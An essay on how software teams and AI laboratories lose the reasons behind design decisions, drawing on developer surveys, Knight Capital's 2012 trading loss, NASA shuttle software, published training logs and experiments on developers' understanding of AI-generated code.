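Developers at Microsoft complained much less about forgetting their own code than about not knowing why other code existed. LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006), in *Maintaining Mental Models*, ran two surveys there and interviewed 11 developers. Of the 104 software engineers who completed the first survey, 17 percent called understanding code they had written a while ago a serious problem. 56 percent said the same about understanding code written by others, and 66 percent about understanding the rationale behind a piece of code, the highest share for any of the 19 problems listed.

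In a second survey, 82 percent of respondents said it took a lot of effort to understand why code worked the way it did rather than some other way, and 73 percent said the same about finding out whether code was a temporary workaround. For understanding what the code was trying to accomplish, the figure was 62 percent.

Survey respondents can exaggerate whatever annoyed them most recently, so it helps that some of the same researchers also watched developers at work. For *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams* (2007), Ko, DeLine and Venolia sat with 17 Microsoft developers for about 90 minutes each and noted each time a developer looked for information, where they looked and whether they found it. Venolia later presented the counts in *The Next IDE* (2010).

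Six of the developers made 18 attempts between them to find out why code had been implemented in a particular way. They got an answer five times, put the question off seven times, gave up once, and were still looking five times when the observer left. The published failure rate of 44 percent is the share of all 18 searches that they put off or abandoned. Excluding the five unfinished searches raises it to 62 percent. Developers who wanted to know what the program was supposed to do failed in only 15 percent of searches.

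Eighteen searches is a small sample, and some teams were fixing bugs, which may have raised unusual questions. Developers who put off a question may also have had an answer by the next morning. But the surveys and the observations used different methods, and both indicate that reasons are harder to find than purposes.

Developers wanted these reasons for practical purposes. For example, someone who finds a variable with a strange value has to decide whether the value is a mistake or the designer foresaw it and chose to ignore it, and the two cases can look identical in the code. All but two of the developers put off at least one decision because they didn't know enough about the design.

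### Why nobody writes the reason down

The Microsoft developers usually looked at the code first and then asked a colleague in person. Many teams had what LaToza and colleagues call a team historian, often the lead developer, who had worked on the code longest and could answer most questions. These conversations were quick and pleasant, and they let people ask follow-up questions. But they interrupted the historian and left no record.

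Developers who had worked to find the reason behind a piece of code almost never wrote it down, so the next person had to start again. To add a one-sentence comment, they had to check out the code, change it and possibly go through review and testing. Some worried that what a colleague had told them wasn't authoritative enough to put in the code. Others feared that if a comment had their name on it, people would treat them as the expert.

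Formal design documents didn't solve the problem. Interviewees said that developers wrote them before a big change, discussed them in a meeting and seldom opened them again. One developer whom Ko and colleagues observed described long meetings that ended in agreement, but said "what never gets written in the spec is why we decided on that". According to the second survey, however, teams kept about half of their internal design documents up to date, and 61 percent of the documents that other teams relied on. LaToza and colleagues couldn't reconcile the survey with the interviews.

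Software architects, who make the largest design decisions, seem to have similar habits. *A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale* (Tang, Ali Babar and colleagues, 2008) analysed 81 responses from practitioners and found that architects value recorded reasons and often use reasons to think through a choice, but face barriers to documenting them. In *To Memorize or to Document*, a survey of 37 people, developers thought some kinds of knowledge were more important to memorise than others, but wanted all of them documented. So the main obstacle is unlikely to be that people don't know documentation is valuable.

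According to Venolia, recording a decision is worthwhile if it takes less effort than the searching it will save. Suppose a team makes 100 decisions and spends ten minutes explaining each, or about 17 hours. If people later ask about only five of them, and each answer would have taken an hour to find, the team has spent about 12 hours more than it saved. But nobody knows at the time which five decisions those will be, and the person who writes an explanation is rarely the one who later saves time.

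Ko and colleagues suggest that teams might do better to write down an answer when somebody asks for it than to record everything. That would avoid most of the wasted effort in the example, but it works only while the person who knows the answer is still around and remembers it. The calculation also changes if the search can fail altogether, because the loss is then whatever damage a wrong guess does.

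### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software error, according to *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015). In its order against the company, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained how code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier caused the loss.

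Knight's order router took large "parent" orders from the firm's trading platform and sent smaller "child" orders to the market. One of its functions, Power Peg, used a running count of the shares traded to detect when a parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counting to a different point in the program. Power Peg would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete, but nobody discovered this because nobody retested it.

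In 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code used a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had previously switched on Power Peg. Knight planned to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that the flag would have only its new meaning. But a technician did not update one of the eight servers. Feldman's case brief, also titled *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, notes that no second technician checked the work.

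When the market opened, the new orders arrived with the flag set to yes. Seven servers handled them properly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), 212 parent orders led to more than four million trades in about 45 minutes.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once the trades began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had the old Power Peg code, so they began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

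Different people at Knight lacked different parts of Power Peg's history. Whoever planned to delete it knew that it existed and what the flag used to mean, but apparently didn't know that the 2005 change had disabled the only thing that made Power Peg safe to run. The people responding on the day didn't work out in time that the old code was running.

Better memory could have saved the firm, but so could other measures. A second person checking the servers would have found the mistake, and an automatic limit on orders would have contained it even if nobody knew the cause. The SEC (2013) fined Knight for inadequate safeguards rather than for poor record-keeping. But the case also shows how small changes can combine. Over nine years, Knight left unused code in place, moved a counter and reused a flag, all of which are ordinary steps. A test of the 2005 change would have passed if it covered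 only the functions Knight was using.

### The Space Shuttle's record of every change

The team that wrote the flight software for NASA's Space Shuttle worked very differently. Charles Fishman described it in his 1996 Fast Company article *They Write the Right Stuff*. About 260 people maintained the 420,000-line program that controlled the shuttle in flight.

The team kept two large databases. One recorded, for every line of code, when and why somebody had changed it and which specification described the change. The other recorded, for every error, how somebody had found it, how it had got into the program, and how every earlier check had missed it. The team then corrected whatever in its way of working had let the error through, and looked for places where the same weakness might have let in others.

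The last three versions of the program before the article had one known error each, and the last 11 had 17 in total. Fishman estimated that commercial programs of similar complexity would have had about 5,000 errors.

This took a lot of paperwork and money. When the team added satellite navigation, it changed 6,366 lines, or 1.5 percent of the program, and wrote 2,500 pages of specifications for the change, about one page for every two and a half lines. The team cost roughly $35 million a year, or more than $80 a year for each line of code in the program.

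A large team can evidently change a complicated system step by step for years and keep the reasons for each step. It's harder to say how much the databases contributed, because the shuttle group also had a single customer, very stable requirements and time to agree on a design before anyone wrote code, each of which probably reduced errors by itself. A low error count also doesn't prove that people understood the program, though the team could hardly have filled in the error database without working out how each fault arose. Because many of the people who knew the program stayed with it, the shuttle project doesn't test Naur's claim that documents alone can't convey a program's theory.

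### Cheaper records

Few organisations could justify spending that much, but some projects record reasons with little effort by attaching them to each change. Developers normally write a short commit message when they save a change to a shared program. According to Al Safwan, Elarnaoty and Servant, people most often want reasons from the history of changes, but these can be hard to find there.

Linux developers are unusually good at writing down their reasons. Contributors have to persuade a maintainer to accept each change, and the maintainer can reject one that doesn't explain what problem it solves. In a 2024 paper, Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis examined the messages developers wrote to describe changes to Linux's out-of-memory killer, which chooses a program to shut down when a computer runs out of memory. They found that 98.9 percent of the changes came with at least one sentence of rationale.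 Experienced developers gave reasons in about 60 percent of their sentences.

This is only one component, and its decisions are bound to be contentious because it destroys users' running work. Counting sentences also doesn't show whether the reasons were complete or whether later developers found them useful. The habit is weaker elsewhere. For *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* (2022), Tian and colleagues read almost 1,600 messages from five active open-source projects. They held that a good message should say both what changed and why, and judged that on average about 44 percent needed improvement.

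Architectural decision records are short text files for larger choices, usually stored with the code. Each describes one decision, the circumstances that led to it and its expected consequences. Unlike a commit message, it has an obvious place for the options the team turned down. But when Buchgeher and colleagues searched GitHub for such records in a 2023 study, they found that few projects used them, and about half of those that did had only one to five. Many teams had apparently tried the idea and dropped it. In projects that used the records more systematically, two or more people usually wrote them over a longer period.

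The difference between Linux and these abandoned attempts may have more to do with incentives than with format. A Linux contributor who leaves out the reason for a change risks having it rejected that week, whereas a developer who skips a decision record usually faces no consequences, and it is a colleague who has trouble years later. This would also explain why Microsoft's teams took better care of the documents that other teams depended on, since those teams could complain.

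Small steps help because someone can ask for the reason behind each change while its author still remembers it. A commit message describes one change on one day, so it doesn't go out of date the way a design document does. But because it explains only that change, a developer who wants to know why a whole subsystem is built the way it is may have to piece the answer together from hundreds of messages, each written to justify a few lines.

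## Staff turnover, secrecy and record-keeping in AI laboratories

Frontier laboratories hire away one another's staff, and most keep their methods secret. Both practices seem likely to cause a loss of knowledge, but the laboratories can also afford to keep people and to replace those who leave. A few organisations have also published unusually full records of how they trained a model.

### How long staff stay

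The most quoted retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of more than 650 million people. In May 2025, it put Anthropic's retention rate at 80 percent (SignalFire, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported 78 percent for Google DeepMind, 67 percent for OpenAI and 64 percent for Meta.

TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* defines the retention rate as the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later. Fortune describes the same rates as covering people hired over the last two years, which would make retention look higher because some of them would have joined only a few months earlier. Either way, the rates cover employees in general, so they don't show whether the people who understood the training pipeline stayed.

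Three months later SignalFire ranked Meta best for hiring and retention, because it had hired two engineers over the past year for each one who left. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) adds that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI is hard to assess, since both had small staffs and short histories. Meta rose from last place to first because the measure changed. The earlier measure is a better guide to how much knowledge a company has kept, since a company can double its engineers while losing everyone who remembers the old code.

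Fortune (2026) reported in August on an analysis by the British data company Zeki Data, which found that OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining engineers while Google DeepMind and, to some extent, Meta were losing them. These are the newest figures, but they don't show how long people stay.

There is even less public evidence about the people who wrote major model papers. The 2022 paper on Meta's OPT-175B model has a footnote for work "done while at Meta AI", which suggests that at least one author had left by the time the paper was published. A footnote like this can't show who left afterwards, or what only they knew.

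### A calculation with ten components

Suppose a training pipeline has ten main components, three people understand each one, and each person has an 80 percent chance of staying through any given year. The chance that a particular person is still there after three years is 0.8³, or 51 percent, and the chance that they have left is 0.488. A given component therefore has a probability of 1 − 0.488³, or 88 percent, of keeping at least one of its three experts. The chance that all ten components do is 0.884¹⁰, or 29 percent.

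An 80 percent yearly retention rate is realistic. Meta's two-year retention rate of 64 percent equals 80 percent a year, if people were equally likely to leave in either year. The table shows the same calculation for the other companies.

| Company | Stays two years (SignalFire) | Stays each year | One person stays three years | At least one of three stays | All ten components keep someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
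| Anthropic | 80% | 89% | 72% | 98% | 79% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 88% | 69% | 97% | 74% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 82% | 55% | 91% | 38% |
| Meta | 64% | 80% | 51% | 88% | 29% |

The last column suggests that modest differences in yearly retention matter a lot once a system has many parts. The ten components and three experts are assumptions, so the column isn't a forecast for these companies.

The calculation also assumes that people leave independently, but colleagues often leave together. Fortune (2026) reported in January that several researchers were leaving Thinking Machines, the start-up led by Mira Murati, in quick succession, at least one of them for OpenAI. If the three experts on each component always stayed or left as a group, each component would have a 51 percent chance of keeping them. The chance that all ten components kept their experts would fall to about 1 in 800.

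Handovers make the loss of knowledge much less likely. Suppose the remaining experts train replacements well enough that every component has three experts again by the end of each year. A component then loses its knowledge only if all three leave in the same year, which has a probability of 0.8 percent. At the original departure rate, the probability that all ten components keep at least one expert throughout three years is 79 percent. Without handovers, Meta would have to cut its departures almost in half to achieve the same result.

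Real handovers are less complete than this, as Robillard's interviews showed, and an engineer who has moved to a rival is presumably less free to answer questions. People who stay also forget. But the calculation leaves out anyone who learns a component by reading its code, and it treats people who join from another laboratory as knowing nothing. Much of what they know about training models will carry over, though they won't know why their new employer's pipeline has a particular filter.

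### Who may know what

A laboratory that restricts who may know about its methods also limits handovers, because staff can pass on what they know only to colleagues who are allowed to know it.

Secrecy towards outsiders is easy to document. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it didn't disclose the model's parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. In the system card, a safety report published with the model, OpenAI (2025) did mention "new supervision techniques" alongside the usual fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

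There is little public evidence about which employees at AI laboratories may see the data mix, the reward signals or the results of a training run, so it is hard to establish how far laboratories keep secrets from their own staff. They have an obvious motive to do so, since engineers who leave for a rival take what they know with them.

Limits on who may know about a component, where they exist, would reduce shared understanding of the system. Suppose only four people in a laboratory are allowed to know how a new reward signal works. A safety tester outside the group notices that the model has started to flatter users, but can't connect this to the signal. When one of the four resigns, the other three can't freely ask around for a replacement, and other staff may not know whom to ask about the signal. The laboratory's policy would in effect have given that component a low truck factor, meaning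 that only a few people would have to leave before work on it stalled.

One public account from inside OpenAI points the other way. In a 2025 video discussion of how the company trained GPT-4.5, staff said the people who design models worked unusually closely with the people who build the computing systems. This collaboration began six to nine months before the training run, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes with quotations. But the run required the two groups to cooperate, so their collaboration may not be typical of the company.

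### What training records contain

Meta set an early example of openness in 2022, when it released its notes on the development of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The notes include the full 114-page day-to-day logbook of the training run.

Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts over two months of training. The prediction error also sometimes rose when it should have been falling. Staff found that they could recover the run by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They noticed that two internal measurements tended to become abnormal when the error rose, and used these to choose where to restart. They also tried a simpler method of updating the weights, but switched back when progress soon stalled.

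A later engineer could learn what to try from this, but the paper doesn't establish why the error diverged. It explains some other choices even less. Zhang and colleagues left out parts of a large text collection because those parts made small trial runs unstable "or were otherwise deemed unsuitable". Someone who wanted to restore one of them would have to find out which reason applied to it and what "unsuitable" meant.

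Marin, an open laboratory that began at Stanford University, describes each experiment in a public GitHub issue and treats the sequence of experiments as a complete record of how a model developed. In its account of an 8-billion-parameter model, Marin admits that it did not plan the training phases in advance but reacted to changing deadlines and whatever data became available. A more polished report could have presented these phases as planned.

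These records helped the team apply a lesson from one model to the next. Late in the 8-billion-parameter run, the prediction error began to rise. The team added z-loss, a small penalty that discourages extreme output scores, to "see if that helps". The penalty helped, and Marin published measurements showing that the model's final layer had been going out of control. When the team later trained a 32-billion-parameter model, it used z-loss throughout, citing the earlier trouble.

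But code doesn't always show what happened in a training run. The Marin team had changed its data preparation code to drop a file containing questions from GSM8K, a standard mathematics test. The computing cluster still held a copy of the data from before the change, so the model trained on the test questions even though the current code excluded them. This lowered its score, because the file presented the questions in a different format from the one the test software used. The team found the old copy while investigating why the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison.

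### Why Marin added QK-Norm

The team also documented one decision in the 32-billion-parameter run well enough to show what it knew and what it was guessing. According to Marin, the team reused a recipe that had worked for the smaller model. Loss spikes came much more often than before, but the model recovered each time. Some outsiders following the run thought it was doomed, while others found the spikes acceptable.

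The team tried several ways of limiting how far a single training step could change the model. These reduced the spikes but did not stop them. Someone accidentally switched off one of the limits for several thousand steps, which may have made things worse. By step 80,000 the team could no longer prevent serious spikes. It rebuilt the stored history used by the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) and later tried a different optimiser. Each attempt looked promising for a while, but the spikes returned.

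The team then added QK-Norm. As a language model processes a token, it compares a list of numbers for that token, the query, with lists for earlier tokens, the keys. The results determine how strongly each earlier token affects what comes next. QK-Norm rescales the queries and keys before the comparison, which helps keep the results from becoming extreme. The team kept the existing weights and gradually raised the learning rate again. The prediction error jumped at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared.

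The team made the switch because its other remedies had failed and researchers elsewhere, including at Google DeepMind, had reported that QK-Norm protected large models against spikes. According to its records, the team hadn't used QK-Norm from the start because its 8-billion-parameter model and a trial run at 70 billion had both been stable without it. In a blunter report on the same episode, Marin staff wrote that they had known QK-Norm was a good idea but hadn't thought they needed it. The records therefore preserve the reasons for the design, including the team's mistaken assumption that it could do without QK-Norm.

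The team's explanation for the spikes is reasonable but unproven. They concluded that the problem lay in the part of the model that compares queries with keys, because adding QK-Norm there stopped the spikes and changes to the optimiser hadn't. But the learning rate also changed at the restart, and the team notes that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-Norm, so better tuning might have worked too.

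The Marin team had no detailed reasons of its own for other choices. It copied the model's dimensions from OLMo 2, another open model of the same size. Copying a working design is sensible, but anyone who wants to know why those dimensions were chosen will have to ask OLMo 2's developers.

The project also shows how openness can make up for missing staff. The run started in June, and Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) notes that universities tend to empty over the summer, as students graduate or leave for internships. People following the project still helped. One suggested that the program skip unusually large updates, and several others gave advice about the spikes. A closed laboratory would have to find that help among its own staff.

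### The restart of SmolLM3

The training of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, fits the case for small steps well. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops AI models, trained it on 11 trillion tokens and described the process in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). About 1 trillion tokens into the run, the model was doing worse than its smaller predecessor had at the same stage.

The team had already tested each change to the data and the architecture, so only a few untested differences remained. The most obvious was that the program split the new model across two chips because it was too large for one. The team trained a small model with and without the split, and the split version did worse. The program had been using the same random seed for both halves, so their starting weights were correlated when they should have been independent. The team found and fixed the fault within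 a day of noticing the gap, then restarted the run.

Working in small steps helped much as its supporters say it should, because the team had few changes to suspect when looking for the fault. But the team also needed saved checkpoints from the old model, because the new model's prediction error looked fine and its test scores were still improving. The fault had also been present in the team's smaller trials, but nobody noticed it because those results seemed plausible.

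Staff memory helped with a different problem. When the prediction error looked noisier than expected, the team remembered a fault in how a program had shuffled its data a few years earlier. A team with no memory of that fault might have taken much longer to find the cause.

The team was less aware of some of its own recent history. Soon after launch, training slowed sharply, partly because of the program that feeds data to the model. The team realised only then that it had never used this program for a large run. The previous model had relied on a different program, which the team copied into the new system because this was quicker than repairing the faulty one. Hugging Face warns that too many such shortcuts can leave a patchwork that is hard to maintain.

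The playbook also records fairly openly how well the team could justify its choices. The team made 12 percent of the training data non-English text because of controlled tests. It added Wikipedia and several other sources for variety, although tests found no effect on performance. When adding more long documents didn't improve the model's handling of long texts, the team could only hypothesise that the existing data already contained enough. A developer who later wants to change the data therefore knows which choices test results support.

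Organisations that publish records like these are probably better than average at keeping them. Hugging Face warns that research papers tend to show only what worked. The largest laboratories may have excellent private logs, but outsiders cannot check whether a new employee could use them to find the reason for an old decision.

### What rebuilding GPT-4 would prove

OpenAI's discussion of GPT-4.5 offers some of the best evidence that laboratories do not steadily lose their knowledge. GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and about two years of planning and work, but staff thought a handful of people could now retrain GPT-4, which had once been hard for the company to train. Deciphr AI attributes the change to experience and better systems. Hugging Face similarly estimates that two or three people could now pre-train a model like Meta's Llama 3.

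Both estimates are informal, but they make it hard to argue that knowledge of how to train models is being lost. If it were, repeating an old project should take more people over time. Instead, laboratories seem to have built much of what they learned into better tools and standard recipes.

However, people can use those tools without knowing all the reasons behind them. Hugging Face recommends starting from an established design because thousands of experiments have exposed its weaknesses. A new team benefits from those experiments even if it doesn't know about most of them. It may run into trouble only when it changes a setting that someone else chose for a good reason. A laboratory can also easily lose a very small team. If two people can train a model and each independently has an 80 percent chance of staying each year, the chance that at least one remains after three years is 76 percent.

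The same discussion describes a bug that suggests OpenAI understood its pipeline less well. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from the video, the run kept crashing about once every hundred or thousand steps, which was rare enough to dismiss easily. The engineers had several unsolved problems with apparently different symptoms, and when they voted on the likely cause, the correct explanation got the fewest votes. The cause was a fault in a simple summing operation in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library written at least partly by people outside OpenAI. Someone found the fault by reading the code and noticing that OpenAI's run used a path that most other users probably never reached. Fixing it cleared up all the symptoms.

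The engineers were wrong about their own system, but they could correct their mistake because the fault was in code that people can read. They also looked for the cause of a rare crash, which a team interested only in finishing the run might not have done. This supports the view that a determined team can restore its mechanistic understanding of a pipeline, if only one fault at a time.

Retraining GPT-4 would not restore the same kind of understanding of the model. OpenAI's staff could predict GPT-4.5's average prediction error, but some of its abilities surprised them. They also said that about half the runs that looked bad turned out to be fine. A small team could use a reliable training recipe to get a model with similar scores without knowing any more than the original builders did about how it produces its answers.

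The new model would also have different weights, and probably different post-training. Suppose a hospital wants to know why the original GPT-4 refused to answer certain questions about drug doses. The rebuilt model might answer them. To explain the old refusals, OpenAI would need the original model, its training data and reward signals, and some record of why staff chose that data and those signals.

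## Whether developers understand code that AI writes for them

The research on forgetting and turnover assumes that somebody understood the code when it was new. This used to be a safe assumption, since programmers can hardly write working code without forming some picture of how it works. It is less safe now that AI tools can write the code for them.

A programmer who writes a routine to discount orders over £100 has to decide what happens to an order of exactly £100, probably gets something wrong at first, and then has to find out why. Someone who asks an AI tool for the same routine can try a few orders, see sensible prices and move on without thinking about the £100 case. They could read the generated code closely and learn as much as if they had written it, but they can finish the job without doing so.

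### Own code, generated code and unseen code

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, a November 2026 experiment, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig compared how well people understood programs they had written with and without AI. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew Java. The three short tasks were to remove a line break from the end of a text, turn percentages into grades, and calculate invoices. Each participant wrote one program unaided and another with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of the third. Participants did not know that their understanding would be tested afterward.

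The experimenter then planted four errors in each of the participant's two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. An error might add one to a number or reverse a condition. Participants had to find the errors by reading the code.

| | Own code | Generated code | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to produce the program | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
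| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per error found (adjusted estimate) | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

Participants searched their own code 20 percent faster than generated code and found 11 percent more of the errors. These are plain averages that the researchers didn't test for significance. They did test the seconds each person needed per error, adjusting for experience, skill, the task and the order of the tasks, and found that people were about 22 percent faster with their own code than with generated code. A difference that large would turn up by chance about 4 times in 100 if there were no real effect (p = 0.043), so the evidence is fairly modest. The gap between generated and unseen code was much bigger and clearer (p < 0.001), so people evidently learn something about a program by asking for it, judging it and fitting it in.

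The assistant saved ten minutes of programming and added only half a minute of searching. But participants also missed more errors in the generated code, and these times don't account for the effect of errors that nobody finds.

Memory explains part of the result. Participants said they recognised 59 percent of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34 percent in generated code. The test also took place in the same session, so it can't show how long the advantage lasts.

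Each program was a single method, and the assistant was a small model that the researchers ran on their own computers. In trials where it had only the task description, it failed the grade task on all ten first attempts. Participants therefore sometimes had to step in, which probably taught them something. Oertel and colleagues think a stronger model could widen the gap by leaving people less to do, or narrow it by writing code closer to what people expect.

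### Larger gaps, and two studies without one

Coding agents, which edit a user's files directly, leave people with even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Some used an agent, while the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets and had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements.

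The students then answered questions about their code from memory. In one kind of question, they had to pick which of two equivalent snippets came from their own program. Chatbot users were right 96 percent of the time and agent users 59 percent, when guessing would give about 50. Agent users also did worse at saying what a piece of their code was for, with 63 percent against 86 for chatbot users. This second gap is more worrying, because a developer can supervise code without remembering its exact wording.

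The two groups scored almost the same, 74 and 75 percent, on questions about what would happen if someone changed the code. Perhaps people who work with an agent can still predict what a change will do but lose track of what each part of the code is for. But Balepur and colleagues suspect that the prediction questions may have been too easy.

The students then had to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. Students who had used an agent earlier did about as well as the others. The analysis suggests that they started from better code but understood it less well, and that these two effects roughly cancelled out, so the finished websites did not reveal the weaker understanding.

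The loss can also affect knowledge that a developer would reuse elsewhere. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster on average, and scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz about the library afterwards (p = 0.010). The gap was widest on questions about finding faults, probably because people without the assistant had run into and fixed more errors.

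Two studies found no overall difference in understanding. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an existing web application of about 3,800 lines, first without and then with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. With Copilot they finished the first part of the work in about half the time and passed 7.2 of 13 automated tests on average, up from 4.2. Their scores on questions about the application were 7.9 out of 15 without Copilot and 7.3 with it, not a significant change (p = 0.59). Everyone used Copilot second, so familiarity with the application might have raised their scores and hidden some harm from Copilot, though tiredness could have had the opposite effect.

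In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 21 students to add user registration to a web application with more than 200 files. On a test of how the system worked, scored from 0 to 1, students with ChatGPT averaged 0.59 and those without it averaged 0.62.

Both studies had small samples, which could easily have hidden a real difference. They also tested knowledge of different code. In the experiments with clear gaps, people answered questions about code they had just produced or a library they had just used. Qiao, Alakmeh and their colleagues mostly asked about a system that other people had written, which participants had to learn by reading, with or without AI. Writing a few dozen lines doesn't teach anyone much about the few thousand around them. So AI may do more harm to what people know about new code than to what they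 know about the existing system. This distinction matters less in the long run, because the new code becomes part of that system and everyone else will ask the people who wrote it how it works.

### Who kept their understanding

People in the same experiment used AI in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of the participants into six patterns of use.

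| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
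| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The first and fourth groups both had the assistant write their code. They differed in the follow-up questions, which took about four and a half minutes. The first group had only two people, so the exact score means little, but other studies support the same conclusion.

In Qiao's study, participants who understood the application better looked back about 11 times at code they had written, compared with twice for the rest. The weaker group spent 24 percent of its time reading Copilot's responses, and the stronger group spent 8 percent. Among Balepur's agent users, those who approved changes file by file scored 78 percent on average, and those who accepted them by sending the next request scored 62 percent. Even the file-by-file reviewers scored lower on average than the students who had written their own code, which is a problem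 for laboratories that hope to replace writing code with reviewing it.

Alakmeh and colleagues sorted participants into three types. Eight "AI-steered" developers relied on AI to understand the system or plan the change, and averaged 0.36 on the test of understanding. Ten understood the system and planned the change themselves but needed help to carry out the plan, and averaged 0.76. Three could do everything alone, and averaged 0.73. These gaps are partly a result of the sorting, because the researchers used the test scores to help decide each developer's type. Three of the eight AI-steered developers also had no access to AI during the first task. The study therefore doesn't show that AI made some developers understand less, though it does show that an overall average can conceal large differences between them.

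None of these researchers assigned people to habits at random. The students who reviewed each file already knew more about web programming, and people who understand a program may find it easier to think of questions about it. So a laboratory that required its staff to ask follow-up questions might gain less than the table suggests.

In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once the help was no longer available.

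People often notice when they understand AI-written code less well. Developers who rated their understanding higher also found errors faster in Oertel's experiment, and Balepur's students could roughly predict their own scores. In Krüger and Hebig's interviews, by contrast, self-ratings did little to predict what developers remembered. Self-ratings may have been more accurate in the two newer studies because participants were judging code they had produced within the past hour or two. But Balepur's agent users still preferred the agent, even though they admitted that they understood their code less well. A participant in Oertel's experiment described checking generated code as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

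### What practitioners report

These experiments lasted a few hours at most. The best source so far on what happens over months is the October 2026 review of practitioners' accounts by Tavantzis and colleagues. Such accounts are weaker evidence than experiments, but they come from working teams.

Many of the writers say AI produces more code than reviewers can read closely, so reviews get shallower. One says code review has turned from a conversation between developers into a check on generated code. Another admits that a change written with AI looks more polished and so seems fine at first glance. Some writers no longer assume, as colleagues used to, that whoever submitted a change understands it and can answer questions about it.

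If this is common, it weakens code review, one of the main ways teams protect themselves against turnover. Review raises a project's truck factor only if the reviewer learns something that the author already knows. If neither has studied the code, neither understands the change, even though both are listed on it.

The accounts also describe a loop in which people who no longer understand their system can't judge what an AI proposes, so they accept more of it and understand even less. One writer says that "supervising Claude requires the very coding skills that may atrophy from AI overuse". Tavantzis and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested whether this loop occurs in teams.

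Records of individual programmers give some hints about the longer term. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records had more of the pattern the study links to AI improved more slowly, except for those on the rosters of elite student competitions. The strongest programmers may use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it, or the competitions may select people who do.

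Practitioners mostly suggest familiar remedies. Some teams won't merge a change until someone can explain how it works, how it could fail and why they chose that approach. One writer never generates more code than they can review in a sitting. This rule, which ties the size of a step to how fast a person can read, is one of the few explicit answers to how large a step in incremental development should be.

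### What this means for laboratories

AI tools wrote part of the code that the K2 team published, and AI developers already use models to write training text and to score other models' answers. But the experimental results can't be applied directly to a frontier laboratory, because most participants were students or freelance developers who had only minutes to learn small programs. Laboratory engineers are more skilled and work on the same pipeline for months. Balepur's students who knew more about web programming understood their code better, even when an agent wrote it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, however, people who worked without AI scored higher than those who used it at every level of experience.

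Other differences make understanding harder to preserve in laboratories than in the experiments. The experiments used models that are now well behind the best ones. Shen and Tamkin, who did their study at Anthropic, expect people to learn even less with agents than with the chat assistant they tested, because composing a question made participants think about the task. Users have far fewer occasions to compose questions when an agent works on its own for a day.

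Speed also makes the problem worse, because the difference in understanding, though small for any one method, adds up when people produce more of them. Suppose two programmers each spend ten hours producing small methods at the average speeds in Oertel's experiment. The one who works alone produces about 24, and the one with the assistant about 41. If each method contains one error, and each programmer then finds the same share of errors as participants in the same condition did, the first misses about 3 errors and the second about 8.

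Knowledge of the design rationale may be most at risk. Until recently, somebody had chosen everything in the pipeline, though not the weights it produced. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to write a filter that removes low-quality web pages from the training data. The agent's filter discards pages with fewer than 200 words, and the engineer approves it after checking that it runs. Two years later, a colleague wonders whether the limit explains why the model writes poor short answers. No one at the laboratory can say why the limit is 200, and better staff retention wouldn't have helped, because nobody there chose it.

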